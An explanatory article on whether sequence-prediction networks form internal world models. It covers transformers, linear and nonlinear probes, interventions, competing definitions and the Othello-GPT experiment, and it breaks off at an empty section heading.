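# Emergent world models inside sequence-prediction networks

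## Sequence-prediction networks and how researchers look inside them

A sequence model is a neural network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The items can be words, moves in a board game, lines of a computer program or frames of a video. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as sequence models of text.

An emergent world model is a sequence-prediction network's internal representation of whatever produced the sequences, such as the board behind a list of moves or the street map behind a list of turns. It forms during training without anyone building it in. Since about 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether networks form such models, how complete the models are, and what would count as evidence for them. The disagreement is easier to follow with some knowledge of what the training task demands and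 what happens between a network's input and its output.

### Tokens and the loss

A sequence model works with sequences of tokens, each of which is a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which is 36 tokens when split into characters and seven when split into words. Splitting text into characters makes sequences very long, while splitting it into words requires a huge vocabulary and cannot represent words outside it. Practitioners therefore split text into common word pieces such as "ing" and "pre". Games are simpler because each possible move can be one token.

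At every position the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and the measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \ln P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens of one sequence, and $\theta$ are the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The sum leaves out the first token because the targets are the same sequence shifted by one place, as *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) explains.

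Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to "pie" after "My grandma makes the best apple", 0.1 to "sauce" and 0.3 to everything else combined. If the text continues with "pie", the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. If it continues with "sauce", the loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over very many sequences.

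The loss usually cannot reach zero, because the next token is often uncertain. If a token follows a given history with frequency $q$ and the model gives it probability $p$, the average loss is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest when $p=q$. For a fair coin the minimum is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. So training pushes a model towards the true frequencies of the next token, given all the preceding tokens. Those frequencies may well depend on a board or a kitchen, even though the formula has no term for either.

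### Inside a transformer

Most current sequence models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and adds a second list that marks the token's position. A stack of layers then revises the list at each position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write layer $\ell$ as two additions:

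$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

A network's activations are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes its input. The running sum $h$, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. The name comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). They point out that whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Their account leaves out a rescaling step, as does this one.

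Attention carries information from one position to another. At the current position the network computes a query vector $q$, and at each position $t$ up to and including the current one it computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The match between query and key sets the weight of that position:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q\cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The operation that turns scores into positive weights with a sum of one is called softmax. The weighted sum of the values, after one more matrix multiplication, goes into the residual stream at the current position. Each layer runs several such attention heads side by side. Later positions get no weight at all, so the prediction at each point depends only on the past.

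The other half of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Its classic form computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. "Neuron" can refer to one entry of any activation, but *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) uses it only for one entry of the MLP's inner list, here $\sigma(W_1h+b_1)$. "MLP neuron" has that meaning below. After the last layer, a final matrix and a softmax turn the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

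### Surface statistics or state

A network with a low loss has learned something about its sequences, but the loss alone is not enough to tell what. The network may have learned only surface statistics, which *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes as "a long list of correlations" with no causal model of the process that produced the sequence. Or it may track the state, meaning the facts about the world at a given moment that determine what can happen next, such as the position on a board.

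A toy example illustrates the difference. A switch starts in the off position. Each of the first eight tokens is "flip" or "wait", chosen by a fair coin. The ninth token is "look", and the tenth is the switch's true state, "on" or "off". One such sequence is: flip, wait, flip, flip, wait, wait, flip, wait, look, off.

A table of adjacent tokens stores, for each pair of tokens, how often the second follows the first. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers, only the matrices at its two ends, can at best approximate such a table. The token before the report is always "look", and over all possible histories "on" follows "look" exactly half the time. The table's best prediction is therefore 0.5 for each answer, which gives a loss of 0.693 on the report, the same as guessing at random. A table that looks further back does no better unless it covers all eight choices. If even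 one choice is outside its view, that choice was a flip with probability one half, and a flip reverses the answer, so the odds stay at 50:50. To get the report right, a table needs a row for each of the $2^8=256$ histories.

Tracking the state takes one bit. Let $s=0$ at the start, replace $s$ with $1-s$ at every "flip", leave it alone at every "wait", and at "look" predict "on" if $s=1$. On the sequence above, $s$ runs through 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the prediction is "off". The loss on the report is zero. (The coin tosses cost 0.693 each whatever the model does, so all the benefit of tracking the switch falls on one token in ten.)

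The 256-row table and the single bit have the same loss on these sequences. On a sequence with nine choices, the table is right only half the time because it can use only the last eight, while the rule for $s$ still works. This is a reason to test networks on sequences unlike their training data, as researchers do. But such tests can mislead in the other direction, as a small hand-built transformer for the switch shows.

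Let one attention head at "look" give equal weight to all nine positions so far, with value 1 for "flip" and 0 for anything else. It adds $c/9$ to the residual stream, where $c$ is the number of flips. An MLP with eight neurons can then compute the bit. With $r(z)=\max(0,z)$, the sum

$$r(c)-2r(c-1)+2r(c-2)-\dots-2r(c-7)$$

equals 1 when $c$ is odd and 0 when $c$ is even, for every $c$ from 0 to 8. This network computes the true state of the switch on all 256 histories, and yet a ninth choice breaks it, because the attention weights become tenths and the neurons' thresholds no longer line up. An observer who had only its answers on longer sequences might conclude that it had never represented the switch at all.

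### Probes

In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, Kenneth Li tells a parable about a crow that sits outside a window, hears two people call out their moves in the board game Othello, and begins to call out legal moves of its own. Listeners cannot tell from the calls alone how the crow does this. Then one of the players finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. Later someone rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to probing a network, and rearranging them corresponds to intervening on it.

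A probe is a small classifier or regressor that takes a network's activations as input and outputs some chosen fact. To train one, researchers run the network on many sequences, save the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and label each saved activation with the true value of the fact, for instance whether the switch was on. They fit the probe to these pairs while the network's own weights stay fixed, then measure its accuracy on pairs that they held back. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

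$$p(h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Each possible answer gets a score that is a weighted sum of the activations. (For a numerical fact such as a date, the probe leaves out the softmax and outputs the weighted sum itself.) A two-layer probe puts a hidden layer in between:

$$p(h)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h))$$

If a probe succeeds, the fact is decodable from the activations.

Before the MLP runs, the residual stream at "look" in the hand-built switch network contains the number of flips but not the bit. A linear probe for the bit can only split that number at a single threshold, and the best split ("on" for three flips or fewer, "off" for more) is right for 163 of the 256 histories, or 64%. A two-layer probe can compute the zigzag from the formula above with its own hidden units and get every history right, even though the network has not computed the bit at that stage. After the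 MLP runs, a linear probe also gets every history right.

This is the main reason many researchers prefer linear probes, though not all do. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, also reports the opposite argument, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Both positions seem defensible to the extent that the case for linear probes concerns what the network has computed, while the case for complex probes concerns what someone could compute from its activations.

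### The untrained network as a baseline

A probe's high accuracy means little without a baseline, which is usually an untrained network of the same design with random weights. A probe can still find information in the untrained network, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. In a transformer with small random weights, for example, attention is close to uniform, so the stream at "look" already contains something close to the number of flips. A two-layer probe could use this to extract the state of the switch, even though the network has learned nothing.

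The effect is large in practice. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached probes to a handwritten-digit classifier before training it, and the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% from the random features alone. The evidence is therefore the gap between a probe's performance on the trained network and the same probe's performance on the untrained one.

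Belinkov describes a further check, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones.

### Interventions

Even a large gap over the baseline does not show that the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

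An intervention tests whether a network uses a piece of information by editing the activations mid-run and letting the rest of the computation proceed. If the network uses the edited fact, its output should change to match the edited state. In the switch network, a probe can read both the bit and the number of flips from the residual stream after the MLP, since the MLP only added to what was there. Reversing the bit at this point changes the answer from "off" to "on". Changing the number of flips there doesn't affect the answer, because the final matrix uses only the bit. But changing the number from four to five before the MLP runs does switch the answer. Whether a network "uses" a piece of information can therefore depend on where in the computation the edit is made.

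Researchers make such edits in several ways. They can push the activation along the direction that a linear probe has found, or erase that direction. For a yes-or-no fact with probe direction $w$, Barez and colleagues give the erasure as

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Researchers can also copy activations from one run into another, which is called activation patching. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". If pasting one component's activation from the France run into the Germany run makes the model answer "Paris", then that component carries information that the answer depends on.

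Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output after an erasure does not prove that the erased information was unused, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. A changed output is not conclusive by itself either, because almost any large enough edit will disrupt a network. The evidence is persuasive when the output changes to the specific answer that the edited state implies.

### How the question arose, 2020 to 2022

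Probing is older than the debate about world models. It flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, and researchers then used it mostly to look for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech or sentence length. The question of world models arose once models trained only to predict the next word turned out to write basic code and solve logic puzzles. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from linguistic form alone, and Merrill and colleagues gave a mathematical argument in 2021 about the limits of learning from form. If the sceptics were right, the models' code and puzzle solutions rested on surface statistics, and the models might fail on unfamiliar inputs.

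Some experiments from the same years suggested the opposite. Abdou and colleagues (2021) reported that the internal representations of language models reflect relations between colours, and Patel and Pavlick (2022) reported something similar for directions. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) found signs that language models keep track of simple true-or-false facts in synthetic tasks. Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained language models on lists of chess moves. The predicted moves suggested that the models followed the board, but the team did not look for the board in the activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes and interventions to look for the board in the activations of Othello-GPT, a small transformer they had trained to continue lists of Othello moves.

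## What counts as a world model

A network could predict legal moves without representing the board in its activations. Toshniwal and colleagues tested for legal moves in chess, while the Othello team looked for the board in the activations. Whether a network that only predicts legal moves has a world model depends on the definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, recall heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what people were arguing about. The survey *World Models* (2026) found no accepted definition, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that nobody can compare strong results under one meaning of the term with results under another.

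The term "world model" has five meanings that matter for sequence models. It can refer to a simulator that predicts the effects of actions, a state that a probe can decode from the network, a state that the network uses, full recovery of the world's states and transitions, or a tendency to learn new tasks in terms of the state.

### Built-in simulators and emergent models

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, a world model is a network that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the process that it has to learn as

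$$s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t,e)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action and $e$ the environment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the same definition in a footnote to *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, with references to Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper and to Yann LeCun, who made such a model part of his 2022 proposal for autonomous agents. Ha and Schmidhuber's network compressed a large number of data samples into a few hidden variables. They then used the learned model to train a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, as *Business World Model* (2026) recounts. The attraction is that an agent can try out actions in the model before it takes them in the world.

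Designers build this kind of simulator deliberately and decide which module holds it and how it learns, so, as Li and colleagues put it, "there is no mystery involved". With an emergent model, researchers first have to find out whether it exists. Wijmans and colleagues, for instance, reported in 2023 that navigation agents without any world-model module had formed something like maps in their memories. Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator, itself a neural network, is a world model in the first sense but need not contain one in the sense that Li and colleagues define.

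### A state inside the network

That definition starts from a world $W$ and an observation function $\alpha$, which turns the world into the network's input. The network is then split at some layer: $f_1$ computes the activations from the input, and $f_2$ computes the output from the activations. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are a read-out function $g$ and a modelling function $\varphi$ such that, for every state $w$ of the world,

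$$g(f_1(\alpha(w)))=\varphi(w)$$

Reading the activations then gives the same description as looking at the world. Both functions must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise any network would satisfy the equation, because $\varphi$ could be defined as whatever $g$ outputs. Usually $g$ is a linear probe and $\varphi$ is a description a person could give, such as the colour of each square on a board. In practice the equation only has to hold approximately.

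This formalizes decodability. Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no comparably simple function could compute $M$ directly from the input, and "emergent" if no such function could compute it from the output.

The switch from the previous section illustrates both. A linear function of the tokens can count the flips but cannot give the on-or-off bit, so the bit qualifies as learned in this sense and the count does not. At "look", however, the network must output the bit, so finding it there is no surprise. The bit would be emergent if the network already held it after the third token, because the output at that point is a 50:50 guess between "flip" and "wait".

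The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it looks because simple counts of which words appear together already contain rough linear models of geography and social relations. Li and colleagues therefore say more work is needed to show that the places and dates Gurnee and Tegmark decoded from language models in 2023 form a learned model.

To separate a state that the network uses from one that is only decodable, Li and colleagues call a world model causal if some function $\varphi_2$ satisfies

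$$\varphi_2(g(z))=h(f_2(z))$$

for the activations $z$, where $h$ picks out an aspect of the output that varies. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. Holding it at zero made the network write negative text, and holding it at one made the text positive. Here $h$ is a human judgement of the tone, because the neuron doesn't settle which character comes next. If $M$ determines the whole output, the model is "causally complete", which Li and colleagues think possible for small synthetic tasks and unlikely for ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems they expect at most local world models, which work only in some situations.

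Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on a similar causal requirement. One of their cases is a direction in the activations of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in images. When researchers held the direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. This shows that the direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about a world model, because no state of the world would make that claim correct and ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation.

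### Definitions that leave the inside alone

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, define recovery of a world purely by what a model can generate. They assume that the world is a finite automaton, meaning a finite list of states and a rule for which token leads from which state to which. A model recovers it if, for every valid state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads there,

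$$L^W(q)=L^m(s)$$

On the left is the set of continuations that the world allows from $q$, and on the right the set to which the model gives positive probability after $s$. They prove that this is the same as allowing exactly the valid next tokens after every valid sequence. (Being almost right about next tokens is another matter, and their tests of coherence are designed to expose the difference.)

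*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines how a model learns rather than the finished model. It counts a network as having a world model if the network tends to learn new tasks as functions of the state, and it tests for this with an "inductive bias probe". Suppose a lamp is green whenever a switch is on, and a network is trained on the lamp's colour for only a few histories. If the network tends to learn functions of the switch's state, it should predict the colour correctly for other histories too.

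### Maps, orreries and simulators

All these definitions seem to make being a world model a yes-or-no question. In the talk *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) argues that it is a matter of degree, which depends on what questions a user can answer with the model and how much work that takes. A map of the solar system shows which planet is farther from the sun, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, can show when the planets will next line up. It can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places, because the orbits are built into the gears. A full simulation of the gravity between the bodies can show this, but it takes much more computation and set-up.

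Andreas puts language models somewhere between maps and orreries. One reason is that when researchers edit a model's activations so that it represents Sundar Pichai as the chief executive of Apple, its representation of Google doesn't change to match. He compares this to tearing out a piece of a map, pasting it somewhere else and expecting the rest to stay consistent.

Mitchell places a lookup table below the map on this scale, if it counts as a model at all. Her own standard is near the top. She describes the world models behind human understanding as compressed models that capture causal structure, can be run as simulations and can yield predictions. She grants that language models may have map-like knowledge of places and orrery-like tracking of who does what in a story, but when she wrote, she knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulation.

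Beckmann and Queloz also use levels, but they base them on what happens inside the network. The first level consists of concepts, the second of facts that link concepts and track changes in the world, and the third of compact circuits that replace many memorised facts with a principle. They argue that language models can reach all three while still relying on crude heuristics, so one model can be at different levels for different tasks.

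### Four hard cases

The standard objection to behavioural definitions is a lookup table of all games. It satisfies the recovery definition, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. Their own equations do not automatically exclude it. If the 256-row table for the switch has one neuron per history, a linear probe with one weight per neuron can store the right answer for every row, and the equations hold. The probe fails on held-out histories because their weights were never trained. It would also do equally well if the rows were shuffled at random, the sort of control Li and colleagues recommend when the probe has very many parameters.

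An untrained network is the opposite case. A probe may recover some of the state from it, but its outputs are useless as predictions, so it does not meet any definition that requires prediction or use.

The third case, a predictor of planetary positions with no representation of forces, is roughly an orrery. Andreas would count it as a limited kind of model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, would not, because they define world models as causal abstractions that capture the laws behind the motion as well as the future positions. Decoding a planet's position or velocity from such a predictor does little to show whether it has a world model, since subtracting one past position from the next already gives the approximate velocity. Li and colleagues cite Takens's more general theorem that, under mild conditions, $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are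 enough to reconstruct the state of an $n$-dimensional system, up to a smooth distortion.

Video generators currently cause the most confusion. *World Models* notes that people may call a generator a world model because it scores well on FVD, a measure of how closely generated clips resemble real ones, even if it cannot take actions as input. The survey proposes calling such a generator a "generative world simulator" and reserving "predictive world model" for systems that forecast the results of actions. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) suggests that the boundary is less firm, since a model that can draw a cup from any angle should in principle be able to simulate a push. Realistic footage alone doesn't show whether a given generator can do this, so it has to be tested.

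| Definition | Lookup table of all games | Untrained network | Planet predictor without forces | Video generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of actions | Yes, if its entries are states | No | No, it only forecasts undisturbed orbits | Only if it takes actions as input |
| Decodable state | Only if the probe can memorise every row | Often, but not through learning | Positions yes, forces no | Unknown without probing |
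| Used state | Only if the probe can memorise every row | No | Positions yes, forces no | Unknown without interventions |
| Full recovery of states and transitions | Yes | No | Undefined, as positions are continuous | Undefined for the physical world |
| New tasks learned through the state | No | Only if the design alone favours it | Perhaps for positions, not for forces | Unknown without new tasks |

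### Compact, causal, usable for planning

The lookup table example suggests that a world model has to be compact. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says that understanding requires an internal model that compresses real regularities and predicts well above chance. On his view, a system that only memorises has no understanding, while most real systems have some, in reliable but disconnected fragments. A table for a switch with 40 choices would need more than a trillion rows, while the rule still needs one bit. So even if a table that never makes a mistake would lack nothing that matters, a network of limited size that is right on long, unfamiliar sequences must have compressed something. It could still have learned a set of heuristics, which can be compact too, so compactness seems necessary in practice but not sufficient.

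"Causal" has two meanings in this debate. Li and colleagues mean that the state inside the network affects its output. Mitchell, like Liu and colleagues, means that the model captures causes in the world. The first requirement seems hard to give up for anyone who wants to explain what a network does. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the second with a pragmatist view of world models as maps for action, in which a hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is but doesn't need to simulate every particle. The reply is that causes matter as soon as conditions change. An orrery, for example, can't show what would happen if the sun became 5% heavier. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) likewise follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating passive prediction from reasoning about interventions. Requiring a model to capture causes adds a great deal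 in astronomy but little in Othello, where the board and the rules already determine what would follow from any move.

Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition and ask only for a representation of the current state. In networks trained on game records, moves are themselves tokens, so if a network tracks the board, adding a move to its input should produce a representation of the next board. This partly answers a reinforcement-learning researcher who might object that a state without transitions is useless for choosing what to do. Zhu makes a related point about text, where predicting the next token sometimes means predicting an action and sometimes its consequences. Planning still requires something that tries out several moves and compares the results. Mitchell raises this problem when she asks what inside a brain or a machine would act as the map's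 user.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

If two people expect the same result from every probe, intervention and unfamiliar sequence but disagree about whether a network has a world model, they disagree only about what the term means. Some definitions from 2026 differ in this way, so no experiment could decide between them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires the capacity to model data from all perceptual modalities, so Othello-GPT doesn't qualify, regardless of what anyone finds inside it. Zhu counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, provided that it supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

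Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, raises objections that experiments can only partly settle. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he argues that language models try to do without the explicit world models of classical software, such as a video game's record of where each character is. Few would dispute that nobody programmed such a record into them. But his definition of a world model, which *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes, requires "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of entities, and researchers can test whether a network's internal state has those properties. In *muddles about models*, he objects that correlating with space or time is not enough for activations to represent them. Researchers can test part of this objection by intervening on the activations to see whether the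 network uses them as locations or dates. Such interventions leave open the philosophical question of whether use is enough for "genuine" representation.

Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still missing, and that "bags of heuristics" might explain some of the apparent successes. Beckmann and Queloz are more favourable, partly because they count linked facts as a form of understanding, while Mitchell wants something closer to a causal simulation. They also accept that networks still use heuristics alongside the better mechanisms. Under either definition, researchers still have to find out which mechanism produces a network's answer on a given task, and whether it still works on inputs unlike the training data.

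## Decodable state and used state: the Othello experiment

Othello is a two-player board game on an 8×8 grid. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour, and a move that flips nothing is illegal. Black can open at C5, D6, E3 or F4. If Black plays E3, the white disc on E4 flips because it now lies between E3 and the black disc on E5. White can answer at D3, which flips the disc on D4. The game ends when neither player has a legal move, and the player with more discs wins.

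A list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied, but not the current colour of each disc, because a disc can change colour many times after a player places it. Whether a move is legal depends on these colours. To predict legal moves reliably, a network that receives only moves therefore has to compute the colours in some form or use a substitute for them.

### Training on lists of moves

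In 2022, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on only such lists. It is a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicates that there are two players, or that C4 and B4 are neighbours. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 human championship games.

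On games outside the training set, the copy trained on random games gave its highest probability to an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The figure was 93.29% for an untrained network and 5.17% for the copy trained on championship games. A blog post about the experiment, *Large language models learn to represent the world*, at first attributed the weaker championship result to the network being too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. Its author later thought it more likely that the random-game copy did better because it had many more games to learn from.

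To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on 20 million games, none of which opened at C5. This removed a quarter of the game tree, yet the error rate was only 0.02%. Some boards from the missing quarter still appear in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position. But the move sequences are new, so the network can't have been reproducing memorised games. It could still have been applying local rules that hold for any opening.

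### Reading the board

The team then tested whether they could decode the board state from the activations. For each layer and each of the 64 squares, they trained a probe to classify the square as black, white or empty. A probe that always outputs "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The table gives each kind of probe's lowest error across all layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
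| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely helped on the untrained network, but it cut the error by a factor of twelve, to 1.7%, on the network trained on random games. The 1.7% was measured at layer 7, where the same kind of probe had an error of 26.2% on the untrained network. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations never exceeded 0.1 percentage points across 100 repetitions with different random seeds.

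Two-layer probes of moderate size did best on squares that had been in their current state for a while, but not for very long. Li and colleagues suggest that the network needs some time to register a change and later begins to forget it.

Melanie Mitchell recalls in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was unimpressed at first. She objected that the activations might contain only a compressed list of the moves, and that a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to work out the board from such a list by itself. The untrained network partly answers this objection, because its activations also preserve information about the moves, yet the two-layer probe could not recover the board from them. But training might store the moves in a form that is easier for the probe to decode, without computing the board. Mitchell reconsidered when Neel Nanda showed that linear probes succeed if they classify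 discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. She and some collaborators tried to disprove that result and failed.

### Changing the board in mid-run

A board that a probe can read might still play no part in the predictions. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the board inside the network and checked whether its predictions changed to match. Suppose that after some partial game the probe reads a board $B$ with a white disc on E6, and let $B'$ be the same board with a black disc there. The intervention then goes as follows:

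1. Run the network on the game as far as layer 4 and take the activation $x$ at the last move.
2. Apply the probe $p_\theta$ to $x$ and compute the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ between its output and $B'$.
3. Leave the probe's weights alone and adjust the activation by gradient descent, with step size $\alpha$, so that the probe reads $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}(p_\theta(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

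4. Put $x'$ in the place of $x$, compute the next layer, and make the same kind of edit there. Continue through layer 8.
5. Compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on $B'$.

The repeated edits are necessary because attention at later layers still reads from earlier positions in the game, where the activations encode the old board state. In one example, the team changed the colour of a disc on C4 at layer 5, but the probe's output at layer 6 showed the old colour again. The new colour persisted after the team edited further layers.

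If $B'$ has $N$ legal moves, the score compares them with the network's $N$ most probable moves and counts the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out, so every mistake counts twice. On 1,000 boards that can occur in a real game, the average error after the edit was 0.12, or about one wrong move in 17 positions. Without the edit, the average error against $B'$ was 2.68.

Another 1,000 test cases used boards that no legal game can reach, such as boards with two disconnected blocks of discs. The average error was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The low error is harder to explain by surface statistics, because the network can't have learned what usually follows boards that never occur in a legal game.

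### Saliency maps and the crow

The same intervention can show which squares a prediction depends on. For a predicted move, Li and colleagues recorded its probability $p_0$, changed the network's internal representation of the disc on one square $s$, and recorded the new probability $p_s$. The difference $S_s=p_0-p_s$ is the square's saliency, and colouring each square by its saliency gives what they call a latent saliency map.

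In the network trained on random games, the squares that matter are mostly those that make the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares matter too, which fits with the players in those games trying to win.

The maps can miss squares that a player would consider relevant. Suppose White moves at A1, with black discs on B1 and C1 and a white disc on D1. Turning B1 white makes the move illegal along this row, because the disc next to A1 is no longer black. Turning C1 white leaves the move legal, because B1 is still trapped between A1 and C1. So B1 has high saliency and C1 has little, even though the move flips both. Similarly, if a move traps discs along two lines, breaking one line leaves the move legal, so neither line stands out. In both cases the map correctly shows which single changes, if any, would make the move illegal.

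In Kenneth Li's parable in The Gradient, a crow calls out Othello moves and, after each one, nudges another seed into place on a windowsill that holds two kinds of birdseed. It then pays special attention to the parts of the grid that might decide whether the next move is legal, the same parts that a saliency map picks out. Li concludes only that the crow has a representation of the game that people can interpret and control. He takes no position on whether it "understands" anything and notes that it may not know what makes a move good.

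### Why decodable does not imply used

A fact is decodable if a probe can read it, and used if editing it inside the network changes the output to match. Work from 2019 and 2020 on language models shows several ways a fact can be decodable, or only seem to be, without being used.

A probe can score well by learning the task itself rather than by reading out what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They compared this with a control task in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The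 difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the hidden-layer probe and 26.0 for the linear probe. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised that probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper explains that control tasks rely on the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random tags. But activations that clearly identify each word do help, so a high control score doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how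 compactly the labels can be described given the activations, which requires less tuning of the probe.

The random tags depend on single words, so a hidden state that changes along a sequence needs a different control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps the whole series of labels between sequences. One of its tasks is parity, which is the same as the flipping switch described earlier. Probes for the true parity were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes for the swapped labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. Results like these make it unlikely that the probe computes the answer itself, but they don't show whether the network uses that answer.

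Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still read the tense of new sentences from these networks. For the simplest network, which adds up a sentence's word vectors, probe accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 82.4% after training on the same amount of mixed-tense text.

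Much of that information came from the word vectors, which had been trained separately. When the vectors started out random, accuracy fell to about 61%, still above the 50% expected from guessing, and mixing tenses in the training data still made no difference. In an artificial version of the experiment, the task was to say whether two strings began with the same letter, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. Probes could tell well above chance whether a string contained a "c", even though the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information. Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, but their result shows that information can be easy to decode from a network that does not use it at all.

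### Removing a property

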